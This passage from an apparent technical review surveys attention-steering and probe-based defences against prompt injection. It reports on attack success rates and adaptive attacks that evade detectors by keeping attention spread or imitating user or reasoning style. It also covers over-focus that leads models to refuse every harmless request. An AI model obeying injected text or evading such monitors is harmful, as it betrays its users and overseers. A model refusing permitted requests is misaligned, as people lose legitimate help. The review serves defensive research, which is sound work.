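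The choice of heads matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model obeyed the system message in 5% to 16% of conflicts when steering was applied only to the heads V-Steer had rejected, against 79% to 86% with the selected heads. Steering all heads worked about as well but produced 14 times as many repetitive, broken answers, though still only 0.29%. V-Steer evaluates each head by the first token alone, so it might miss the right heads when an injection leaves the opening of an answer unchanged and takes effect later. Zeng and colleagues report no test of this.

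### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues offer a theory of how much boosting an instruction helps against conflicting text. The theory builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that models a step of a language model as a simple reasoner. The reasoner holds a list of facts, each on or off, and reads a list of if-then rules. At each step it spreads its attention evenly over the rules whose "if" part holds and adds up their "then" parts. Some rules come from the instruction, such as "if someone asks for the access code, refuse". All other rules count as competing, whether they come from the user's question, a retrieved page or the reasoner's own earlier steps.

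Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step. (Here $k$ is a count, not a key.) After the boost, each instruction rule gets a share $e^B/(m e^B + k)$ of the attention and each competing rule gets $1/(m e^B + k)$. A hostile rule does harm if it switches off a true fact or switches on an unsupported one, and for that its strength multiplied by its share must pass a fixed threshold. Because the boost reduces the share, the strength needed to override grows by a factor of

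$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule and $B = 2$, this factor is about 4.2 for one competing rule, about 1.6 for nine, and 1.06 for ninety-nine. A boost that has a strong effect in a short prompt may therefore have almost none in a long one. The operator could compensate by raising $B$. With nine competing rules, a $B$ of about 3.5 brings the factor back to 4.2.

The drawback is that the share of every competing rule, harmless or hostile, falls by the same factor. Both the text that a user wants summarised and a command hidden inside it count as competing rules. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that harmless rules keep working as long as their share stays above a threshold. Below the threshold, the reasoner follows the instruction and ignores the details of the task.

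By the same mathematics, a large $k$ helps the attacker when a hostile rule cancels the conclusion of an instruction rule. Attention is then spread over so many rules that each instruction rule gets little weight and may fail to switch on its fact even without opposition. Every completed step also increases $k$ by adding a row that always applies, so a boost should weaken as an answer gets longer.

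The theory assumes that all applicable rules have equal scores before the boost, and its relevance to attacks depends mainly on this assumption. An attacker has every reason to violate it. If hostile text scores higher than the instruction by exactly $B$, the boost only makes their scores equal. The theory also places hostile rules outside the boosted span and treats text as a countable set of simple logical rules, which nobody can identify in a real prompt. It is better suited to predicting trends, such as weaker protection with more competing text, than to calculating a safe value of $B$.

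Guardieiro and colleagues tested the predicted direction of the effect on a small model trained to reason with such rules. They appended text that the Logicbreaks work had shown to cause failures, repeated it to strengthen the attack, and varied only $B$. With a larger $B$, it took more repetitions to make the model forget a fact or suppress a rule. In a third attack, meant to force a chosen outcome, repetition made the model's output depend less and less on its input, and a larger $B$ slowed this down. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$. The results agree with the theory, but the researchers didn't adapt the attack text to the boost.

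### Results on ordinary tasks and open conflicts

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with other methods on Llama 3 8B, using 15 tasks that ranged from answering in a given emotion to avoiding toxic language. The table gives average success for each type of task. In the jailbreak tasks, the instruction was to comply with harmful requests, and a harmful answer counted as a success.

| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Toxicity |
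|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 86% | 69% | 0% | 63% | 64% |
| PASTA | 89% | 82% | 0% | 56% | 58% |
| SpotLight | 79% | 93% | 3% | 58% | 58% |
| InstABoost | 93% | 88% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

InstABoost is the only one of the three attention methods that never performed clearly worse than the written instruction. The comparison somewhat favours it, since Guardieiro and colleagues tuned its strength and SpotLight's for each task but kept PASTA's fixed. Most of these tasks also contain little text that competes with the instruction, so they are a weak test of the dilution that the theory predicts.

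Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system and user messages openly conflict. For example, the system message might call for at least ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five. Without a control, three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system message in fewer than 18% of cases. With V-Steer, they followed it in 70% to 92%. When the researchers instead added a sentence to the system message saying that the model must always follow its constraint, the rate never exceeded 32%. The added sentence barely changed which attention heads favoured the user's instruction, which may explain why verbal emphasis has so little effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention steering reached 58% to 79%, below V-Steer in every version of the test.

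These tests use conflicts rather than adaptive attacks, since nobody rewrote the user's demand to get past V-Steer. In the main tests, V-Steer also located each demand by matching the benchmark's record of its text, and an operator facing a real injection does not have such a record.

A second benchmark, IHEval, comes closer to indirect prompt injection because some of its conflicting instructions arrive in tool results. On those cases, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero with or without V-Steer, and 11% when Zeng and colleagues added a written reminder of which messages take priority. The model also scored zero when the instructions agreed, so its failures may be partly due to how it handles tool results. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the special formatting that each model uses for tool results.

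### Wrong boundaries

The versions of V-Steer that find the spans with less help show how much it depends on precise boundaries. The table gives the range of obedience over four versions of the Control Illusion prompts.

| Model | No control | Exact demands marked | Whole messages marked | Spans found automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7–11% | 79–86% | 49–84% | 34–58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9–10% | 70–76% | 69–74% | 32–37% |
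| Llama 3.1 70B | 4–18% | 75–92% | 80–89% | 29–38% |

The automatic version groups heads by where they attend and takes the two stretches of text that attract the most attention. It works poorly on harmless conflicts, and it would let an attacker influence the boundaries, since the wording of a passage affects how much attention it gets. Zeng and colleagues also had another language model pick out the two demands, and it came close to the exact boundaries when given an example. In an attack, however, that model would read the hostile text too.

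Marking whole messages looks adequate in this table because the user messages contain little besides the demand. In IHEval's task-execution tests, the user message also contains the material to work on. There, V-Steer raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 38% to 46% with precise spans, but the score fell to 15% with whole messages marked, because the control suppressed text that the model needed. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, marking whole messages lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.5 points. Weaker suppression reduced the loss to 1.9 points, but obedience in conflicts reached only 61%.

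Low benign utility on tasks with long user messages or documents is a sign that the boundaries are too wide. Boundaries that are too narrow let injections succeed only in certain places, such as the end of a tool result. An operator can check for both problems by shifting each boundary a few tokens in either direction and repeating the test.

An attacker may be able to exploit the way a span is marked. PASTA and SEKA let users highlight text by enclosing it in markers such as asterisks. If the software searches the assembled prompt for these markers, anyone who can add text to the prompt can highlight their own words. Taking the span's boundaries from the software that assembles the prompt avoids this.

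### Hostile text inside the boosted span

A boost strengthens whatever the span contains. The jailbreak tasks show this most clearly: with the harmful instruction in the prompt but no boost, Llama 3 8B never complied, and with InstABoost it complied in 59% of cases. Guardieiro and colleagues count this as a success, because they were testing whether the method could enforce any instruction. An operator should read it as a warning. If an application pastes a customer profile or a retrieved document into its system prompt and then boosts the whole prompt, an injection in the pasted text gets the boost as well. (Random steering vectors did even more damage, at 83%, so breaking a model's refusals doesn't take a well-aimed control.)

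Boosting also makes a model more likely to accept false statements. In one of PASTA's tests, the prompt gave an old fact and an invented new one, for example that a famous basketball player now plays baseball. LLaMA-7B preferred the invented fact in 59% of cases without steering, and in 99.6% when PASTA emphasised it. The test was meant to show that a model can accept updated information, but boosting a span that contains a poisoned document would strengthen the document's influence in the same way. Venkateswaran and Contractor improved question answering by boosting the relevant passages among distracting ones, but they leave the effect of boosting adversarial text to future work.

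The operator's labels alone determine how the spans are ranked. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this by applying V-Steer to prompts that attributed one demand to a chief executive and another to an intern. When they boosted the intern's demand, Llama 3.1 8B followed the executive in 15% of cases, down from 42%.

The sign of this problem is an *introduced compromise*, an attack that fails without the control and succeeds with it. To find these attacks, the operator can place the same injection inside and outside the span and run each version with the control on and off. CounterSteer, which edits tool results instead of the trusted text, doesn't have this particular problem.

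### Over-focus that drops task details

A model can follow the boosted instruction and still fail the task. With PASTA, the older model GPT-J answered in the required format 92% of the time, up from 29%. But the share of answers that also named the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%, which an evaluation of the format alone would have missed.

SpotLight can fail in the same way when its target is high. Guardieiro and colleagues instructed a model to sound sad and asked it to define art. The model gave a sad answer at a target of 20%, but at 40% it talked about its sadness and never mentioned art. They attribute this to SpotLight's enforcement of its target, which can leave too little attention for the user's text. The model still answered the question when InstABoost multiplied the instruction's weights by 19, though InstABoost's relevance scores declined slightly at high strengths.

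A model can appear safe because it focuses too heavily on the privileged text or because its output has broken down. When Zeng and colleagues raised V-Steer's multiplier on privileged values from 3.5 to 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting hijacking rose from 57% to 87%, but its score on a classification task fell from 87% to 53%. They attribute much of the apparent gain at such extreme settings to incoherent output. Before crediting a control with blocking an attack, an operator should check that the model still completed the user's task and read some of the answers.

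### Needless refusals

When the boosted text is a safety instruction, over-focus makes the model refuse harmless requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested this with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to "blow up" on social media. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every one of them. SpotLight at its 10% target left the rate of helpful answers about the same or slightly better on average, but slightly worse in two of the seven models. Raising the target made the models refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. A test at one strength can't reveal this trade-off, so the operator needs to measure both kinds of refusal at several strengths.

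Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, argue that boosting itself is the problem. PASTA, SEKA and InstABoost are designed only to amplify an instruction. SpotLight can limit its boost when the instruction already has enough attention, but it can't push the instruction's influence below its natural level on a harmless question. In their tests on the small model Gemma 3 1B, even without boosting, a one-sentence safety instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 27% to 14% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 12% to 20%.

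They propose to optimise the instruction offline so that it has a strong effect on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones. To measure the effect, they compare the vector that enters an MLP at the last token of the request with the instruction present, $a_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $a_{\text{without}}$:

$$\lambda = \frac{a_{\text{with}} \cdot a_{\text{without}}}{\lVert a_{\text{without}} \rVert^2}$$

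When the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they did in these models, a $\lambda$ near 1 means the instruction changes little. The optimisation raises $\lambda$ on harmful requests and applies a penalty, weighted by $\rho$, for any departure from 1 on harmless ones. A very low $\rho$ cut compliance with harmful requests below 2%, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless ones. At a moderate $\rho$, the best optimised instruction reduced both kinds of error by about 4 percentage points.

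The method changes the instruction without changing the model's computation, so it isn't an internal control. Dherin and colleagues didn't compare it directly with boosting, and their main tests used direct requests to models from a single family, with no injected text. Their criticism of PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost doesn't depend on such a comparison, because each formula can only raise the instruction's share of attention or leave it unchanged. SEKA's edit can lower a marked token's score for some queries, but the method doesn't target that effect at harmless requests.

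## Controls that read the context to decide when to act

Most of what a deployed system reads is harmless, so the side effects of an always-on control fall mainly on people who aren't under attack. For this reason, *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts a detector in front of its steering. The side effects need not be large. Russinovich's always-on control kept 93–100% of benign utility, though it did more harm on tasks that required reasoning over the edited tool results.

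A gate avoids these costs only if its decisions are right. Let $A$ be the share of attacks that would succeed without the control, $m$ the share of those that the gate misses, and $r$ the share that succeed even when the control switches on. The attack success rate is then

$$A\,\big[\,m + (1-m)\,r\,\big]$$

Better steering lowers $r$ but does not change $m$. If the gate misses a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded, the rate can't fall below a quarter of $A$. Attackers have the most direct influence over $m$, through the wording of the planted text. If the gate fires on harmless text, it brings back the problem it was meant to avoid.

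### Attention that collapses onto a few tokens

ICON, the gated attention control of Wang and colleagues, rests on an assumption about how injections succeed. An agent doing its job draws on many parts of a long context, whereas an injection that takes over has to force attention onto itself. ICON measures this with entropy. For each head and each token $i$ that the model writes, it computes

$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}\log \alpha_{ij}$$

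where $N$ is the number of tokens in the context. $E_i$ is 1 if the head spreads its attention evenly over the whole context and 0 if a single token gets everything. In a context of 1,000 tokens, a head that divides its attention evenly among ten of them has an entropy of one third. The head's Focus Intensity Score is 1 minus the average of $E_i$ over the answer, so a high score means concentrated attention.

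ICON uses these scores to pick a few layers that are sensitive to attacks. For every head in those layers, it records the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropy. With four layers of 32 heads, these three statistics give 384 numbers, which are the input to a small neural network with about 31,500 parameters. Training took less than two minutes on 255 examples. To make the attacks hard to spot, Wang and colleagues had a language model revise them until they worked and resembled ordinary task content.

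When the detector fires, ICON selects the tokens with the largest attention weights in each head with an abnormal score and multiplies those weights by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If an injection holds 80% of a head's attention and $\gamma = 0.1$, rescaling cuts the injection's share to 29% and raises the share of everything else to 71%. ICON reinforces the task only through this rescaling. It has no list of task tokens, and its mask does not depend on who wrote the tokens it suppresses. A head that copies an account number from a genuine invoice would plausibly concentrate its attention too, so a false alarm during copying would suppress the account number.

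The table gives averages over three kinds of attack. The guard model is Qwen3Guard, a separate language model trained to detect unsafe content.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Guard model | ICON | Utility under attack: no defence | Guard model | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 32.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 43.1% | 43.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 20.7% | 20.9% | 29.7% |
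| Mistral 8B | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 15.9% |

The guard model stops slightly more attacks than ICON, but it also stops the task. ICON has higher utility because it lets the agent continue. Wang and colleagues report a utility gain of over 50%. In this table, the relative gain over no defence is 25% to 49%, and gains exceed 50% only in their tests on agents that read images. They also give one benign-utility figure per model rather than one per defence, so the results don't show how much false alarms reduce utility when nobody is attacking.

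The attackers in these tests couldn't see the model's internals and didn't tune their text against the trained detector, so the 0.4% is little evidence of how the gate would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Judging by the entropy formula, such an attacker would probably aim for an injection that succeeds while attention stays spread out. The gate also missed some unfamiliar attacks that weren't tuned against it. It detected 97–98% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents working in simulated applications such as email and banking, but only 80–85% in another agent benchmark, InjecAgent.

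### Whether attention gives an attack away

Before ICON, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that attacks shift the attention of some heads from the original instruction to the injected one. They called this the distraction effect. Their detector measures how much of the last prompt token's attention goes to the instruction rather than the data, and averages this share over the heads that reacted most during calibration. A low average counts as a sign of attack.

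The method works very well on short prompts. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for it on each of six models. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran the same detector on AgentDojo in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, it performed close to chance for most model families. They attribute this to long, structured tool outputs. The detector treats lost attention to the user's request as a sign of an attack, but a long list of bank transactions can also draw attention away without containing an injection. Their own classifier, which weights every attention head by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs, did better overall but still transferred poorly to AgentDojo.

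This seems to contradict ICON's 97–98% detection on the same benchmark, but Attention Tracker measures where attention goes, while ICON measures how concentrated it is. ICON's detector was also trained on agents using tools. Concentration may therefore remain informative in long contexts where the instruction's share of attention does not. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples and didn't test ICON, so the disagreement is unresolved.

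An injection can also attract attention and still fail. BASIS therefore applies two linear probes to how each attention head splits its attention between instruction and data. One probe estimates whether an injection is present, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores are high, though the same gate could switch on an internal control instead. In a sentiment-classification test, Qwen3 8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks under the plainest instructions and all 500 under the two most protective versions. Attention Tracker rejected all of these resisted attacks, so the user's task was not done. BASIS rejected between 0% and 12% of them, depending on the instructions. BASIS did worse on translation, where it rejected 31% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, averaged over six models.

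The two probes rely on largely different heads. On Qwen3 8B, the presence probe needed about 10 heads and the obedience probe 100 to 300. The presence score predicted obedience with an AUROC of only 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the obedience probe. A control that fires whenever attention moves toward an injection will therefore often intervene when the model would have ignored the injection anyway.

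Qin and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who could see the probe scores. With ordinary attacks, $A$ was 10% and $m$ was 6%, so 0.6% of attacks got through. The strongest adaptive attack raised $A$ to 90% and $m$ to 27%, so 24% got through. BASIS blocked the other three adaptive attacks completely, though each test used only 50 samples. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Attention Tracker, where every adapted attack that evaded detection also made the model give the attacker's answer.

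### ARGUS and the smallest sufficient dose

ARGUS uses a gate to decide when to apply a steering vector. It protects models that take images, video or audio, in which an attacker can hide instructions. Lu and colleagues first completed each attacked prompt with two answers, the correct answer to the user and the one the attacker wanted. A linear probe distinguished the two almost perfectly in most layers. Steering the middle layers against the probe's weight vector made the model follow the user, and steering along it made the model follow the attacker.

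Even when steering was strong enough to stop every attack, the model answered the user less accurately than it did without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspected that the steering direction also contained something that harmed general performance. They found further directions, at right angles to the first, that separated the two behaviours nearly as well. ARGUS takes a weighted average of these directions. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent, without changing the model itself, to make the correct answer to the user as probable as possible despite the injection.

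The next step is to choose the strength. Lu and colleagues fit a new probe along the chosen direction, with weight vector $w$ and offset $b$. For an activation $a$, the score $w \cdot a + b$ is positive when the model appears to be following the attacker. Subtracting $\alpha w$ from the activation lowers the score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. The target is a score of $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin based on training examples in which the model followed the user. The smallest dose that reaches the target is

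$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right)$$

With $\tau = 2$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 4$, a score of 3 gives a dose of 1.25 and a score of −1 gives 0.25. The dose is zero for scores of −2 or below. ARGUS gives the first token of the answer a fixed dose and uses the formula for every later token.

The formula is in effect a second gate, one that scales the correction with the score. An attacker who finds wording that lowers the score while the model is still set to follow the injection therefore gets a weaker correction. As a final check, ARGUS uses a probe in the late layers to read the last token of the answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still appears to be following the attacker.

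| Input | Attacker's instruction carried out: no defence | ARGUS | User's question answered correctly under attack: no defence | ARGUS | Correct with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1% | 0.1% | 30.9% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Video | 28.2% | 0.1% | 25.4% | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| Audio | 12.6% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on clean inputs did not change, because the first detector almost never fired on them. The final check mattered most for images, where 4.3% of attacks succeeded without it. The search for a better direction added 1.4 to 3.6 points of accuracy under attack. Most of the benefit came from parts other than the calculated dose, which added less than a point for images and audio and did slightly worse than a fixed dose for video.

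Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the model's weights or the system prompt. Their test attacks all used the same framing and were meant to make the model output a random string. They varied the attacks more during training, but the test doesn't show how well the probes would work against injections written to blend in with the user's task.

### Reading who seems to be speaking

A gate could also look for text that the model mistakes for a trusted speaker's. The probes that Ye and colleagues trained to recognise roles respond more to style than to tags. In a test on a single conversation, removing or changing the tags made little difference. The probe gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when it had the correct tags, 83% when it had no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped everything in user tags.

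These readings also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying only how the surrounding text presented it. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe scored the command as least like user text to 70% when it scored it as most like user text. In a second experiment, the injected text imitated the model's reasoning, and success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. Rewording the imitations in a plainer style, with the same argument, reduced average success from 61% to 10%.

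An operator knows the true source of every span, so a control could trigger when a probe classifies a tool result as user text. Ye and colleagues suggest this kind of detection as future work. If sounding like the user is what makes the model obey, an attacker who disguised the text to get past the control would also weaken the attack. But style might affect the probe's reading and the model's obedience separately, and an attacker could then look for wording that lowers the reading while the model still obeys. Harmless tool results could also trigger the control, because emails and chat logs are full of text that sounds like a user.

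### Steering along role directions

Changing the activations but not the text can test whether a probe's reading reflects a cause of an attack's success. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, tried this on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. After reproducing the original study's main effects, he steered along the probe's reasoning direction, which changed the probe's reading but hardly affected how often attacks succeeded. With the reading held at about 0.93 in both cases, attacks written in the reasoning style succeeded 75% of the time, and plainer versions succeeded 25% of the time.

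Mogford first took that as evidence against a causal role, but he withdrew the conclusion after a positive control showed that his method was too weak to settle the question. For the control, he built a direction from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused, which should have changed behaviour if steering could do so at all. Pushing successful attacks toward refusal lowered their success rate only from 75% to 62%, and pushing refused attacks toward compliance didn't raise theirs.

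He next replaced the activations of the styled text with those of the plainer text. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size had the same effect. He also doubted that the probe measures the cause because about 95% of the difference between the two styles lay outside the probe's role directions, and because the probe no longer predicted success among attacks written in the same style. One of the original study's authors replied that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of role and were never meant to be the causal vector. He argued that the evidence for causation comes from the experiment that kept the command fixed and varied its presentation.

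A later experiment on the same forum found a direction that does change behaviour. Using the same model, it took the activations for one injected command presented as user text and subtracted those for the same command presented as tool output. Adding this difference raised attack success from almost nothing to nearly 80%, and subtracting it from commands presented as user text brought success close to zero. Random vectors did not have this effect. The experiment had only 50 runs at each strength, and the two presentations may differ in more than role.

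The experiments suggest that something close to perceived speaker affects the model's behavior, but they don't show that the particular direction a role probe reads does. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in agents, steering along a direction that identified roles well barely changed attack success. A gate built on such a probe might still detect attacks, but nobody has shown that evading it would make an attack harder or less effective.

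### Probes that learn position and length

A more basic doubt is whether gates detect injections at all. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines linear probes that read an agent's activations just before it acts. It follows the training method of *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose defence, AGRI, uses such a probe to trigger a written warning in the agent's reasoning. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs.

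In AgentDojo these moments differ in more than the injection, because injections arrive at predictable points in a task and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the step number, the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. Without using the text or the model's activations, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 in applications they had been trained on. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a probe has detected an injection.

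Two comparisons exposed the problem. A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection, so position can't distinguish it from the attack. A *look-alike* is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The seven-number classifier fell to 0.65–0.75 against clean twins and 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes. The standard probes ranked attacks above their twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87, but at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. An internal control gated by such a probe would switch on for most harmless inputs that arrived where an attack would.

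### Training on clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath's repair mainly changes the training data. They added clean runs of the same tasks, including each attack's twin, so that position no longer predicted the label. They also added look-alikes as negative examples and attacks stripped of their formatting as positive ones, so that formatting no longer predicted the label either. Their linear classifier was slightly different too, but with the old training data it still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes. The table gives medians over six open models.

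| Flagged by the probe | Familiar applications: standard | Repaired | New applications: standard | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions meant for people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent (stricter threshold) | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

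Both additions were necessary. With only the twins added, the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes, and with only the look-alikes added, it still flagged 37% of twins. The clean examples also had to come from the same moments as the attacks. Adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to only 45%, while adding the twins reduced them to 22%.

The repair is incomplete. At the default threshold, the repaired probe missed many unformatted attacks in new applications. In familiar applications, it still flagged 49% of harmless notices that appeared in attack formats for which the training data had no look-alikes. The choice of threshold can also change which probe performs better. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of a new application's own normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that fooled the agent, and the repaired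 probe caught 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, which hides much of the shortcut.

The same checks apply to the gates described earlier. ARGUS's first detector learned from pairs of inputs with and without an injection, but in the image pairs, only the injected version had a block of text added beside the picture. The detector could have reached its nearly perfect accuracy by recognising the block. Testing it on pictures with a harmless caption in the same place would show whether it did. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attacks optimised against their probes, so even a gate that passes these checks may fail against an attacker who knows it is there.

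## How to design a fair stress test

A low attack success rate with the control on doesn't by itself show that the control works. The attacks may have been too weak for that model, or the control may have left the model unable to do anything. An operator can rule out both explanations by running every test case four times, once for each combination of control on or off and attack present or absent.

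| | No attack | Attack in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Control off | How well the model does its tasks | How often the attack works on its own |
| Control on | What the control costs in ordinary use | Which attacks still work, and whether the model still does the task |

Comparing the two runs without an attack shows how much the control reduces benign utility. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests eight defences but leaves out ordinary cases, and it warns against ranking the defences by attack success alone. The attacked run with the control off is just as important, because if the attack fails there, the test can't show whether the control blocks anything.

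All four runs should use the same cases and the same software, ideally in one session. Russinovich ran the unprotected model gpt-oss-20b several times on one set of attacks, and the attacks succeeded between 43% and 49% of the time, even though the model always chose its most probable next token. A baseline from another day or paper could therefore create a false improvement of several points or hide a real one.

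### Blocked and introduced compromises

Suppose that attacks succeed in 60 of 180 cases without a control and in 30 with it. Two very different controls could produce this result:

| Outcome of the attack | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only without the control (blocked) | 30 | 45 |
| Succeeds only with the control (introduced) | 0 | 15 |
| Succeeds either way | 30 | 15 |
| Fails either way | 120 | 105 |

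Both controls halve the attack's success rate, but control B also made the model fail in 15 of the 120 cases where it had been safe. An attacker who worked out what those cases had in common could produce more of them. The net rate doesn't show these new failures, so a report should give both the number of failures each control prevented and the number it caused.

Russinovich counts both blocked and introduced compromises for his own control, CounterSteer, and its rivals. CounterSteer reduced successful attacks on GLM-4.5-Air from 40 to 10 of 180, blocking 30 and introducing none. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text in the prompt (unrelated to the attention control SpotLight), reduced successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 85 to 74 of 176, blocking 21 but introducing 10. On Llama 3.1 8B, spotlighting introduced ten compromises and left the model more vulnerable than it was with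 no defence.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which ignores every case that came out the same way with and without the control. If the control made no difference, each remaining case would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The test gives the probability that chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That probability is about one in 500 million for control A's split of 30 to 0, about one in 7,000 for control B's 45 to 15, and 7% for spotlighting's 21 to 10, which is too high to rule out chance.

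Control B passes this test easily. A small p-value shows that a control blocks more attacks than it introduces, but the attacks it introduces may still be many or harmful.

Some compromises that a control appears to introduce are noise. In 127 attacked cases that Russinovich ran twice without a control, the attack succeeded only in the first run in seven cases and only in the second in nine. An operator can measure this noise by repeating the attacked run with the control off. If the control still appears to have introduced a compromise in some case, the operator should run that case several more times with the control on and off.

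### What the attacker knows

The weakest attack in common use is a fixed list of texts written before the control existed. A stronger attacker can query the protected system and revise the text after each failure. This attacker may see only the model's answer, or also scores such as a detector's confidence. A better-informed attacker has read the published method and, if the model's weights are public, can rebuild the control. The best-informed attacker has the exact vector and its strength, and can calculate how each change of wording affects the protected model.

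An attacker's knowledge of a defence can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. An automated search for attacks succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

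Keeping the vector secret may add little protection once the method is public. Russinovich reran his published procedure as an attacker would and got a vector almost identical to the deployed one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.975. The procedure always selects the same training examples, which made the match easier. With 50% more examples, the similarity was about 0.9, and he didn't test attacks built on that version.

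More knowledge doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, because the attacker also needs a good search method. With the exact vector, Russinovich's attack got the model to make the attacker's tool call in 2 of 52 cases. A simpler search, which saw only the model's outputs and tried 24 wordings per case, succeeded at least once in 3 of 18 cases. This comparison is rough because the cases differed, but on the unprotected model, the texts from Russinovich's attack also did slightly worse than the plain injection, with 22 successes against 26. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks like this one still unreliable. In a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

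A test report should state what the attacker knew and how hard the attacker tried. Testing the unprotected model too shows whether the attack was effective to begin with.

Adaptive attacks also make it harder to count introduced compromises. One of Russinovich's two successful texts worked only with the control on, so the control introduced the compromise for that text. The whole case should count as an introduced compromise only if the attacker couldn't find another text that works with the control off. The attacker should therefore get the same number of tries with the control on as with it off, and the operator should compare the best result from each.

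### Why fixed attack texts overstate safety

Several re-evaluations in 2025 showed how far a fixed list can mislead. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Their developers reported attack success near zero, but they based that figure mainly on a single injected request, to print a fixed phrase. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* retested both with thousands of combinations of user tasks and injected tasks. The table gives the range of average scores on the attacker's task across two benchmarks.

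| Version of Llama 3 8B | Hand-written attack | Optimised attack | Optimised and adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46–52% | 100% | 100% |
| StruQ | 3–10% | 80–88% | 100% |
| SecAlign | 6–14% | 24–72% | 46–88% |

Greater variety raised the scores a little, and optimisation raised them much more. The optimised attacks take a lot of computation, so their columns cover only 50 cases in one benchmark and 25 in the other. Adapting an attack didn't always help. The adapted hand-written attack did slightly worse than the original against SecAlign.

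The retest also found that the defenses reduced the model's utility, which the original studies had missed. Those studies compared the protected and unprotected models' answers with an older model's and found that both did about equally well. On tasks with known correct answers, the model scored 0.65 without protection, 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

Defences for agents failed in much the same way. Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases and adapted an attack to each of eight defences, which ranged from detectors to retraining. Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. On an agent built on Llama 3 8B with no defence, the original attacks had succeeded in only 9% of cases. The adapted texts were stronger than the originals, so this comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agent easier to hijack. The attackers also had full access to the agent and the defences,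 which is more than most real attackers have.

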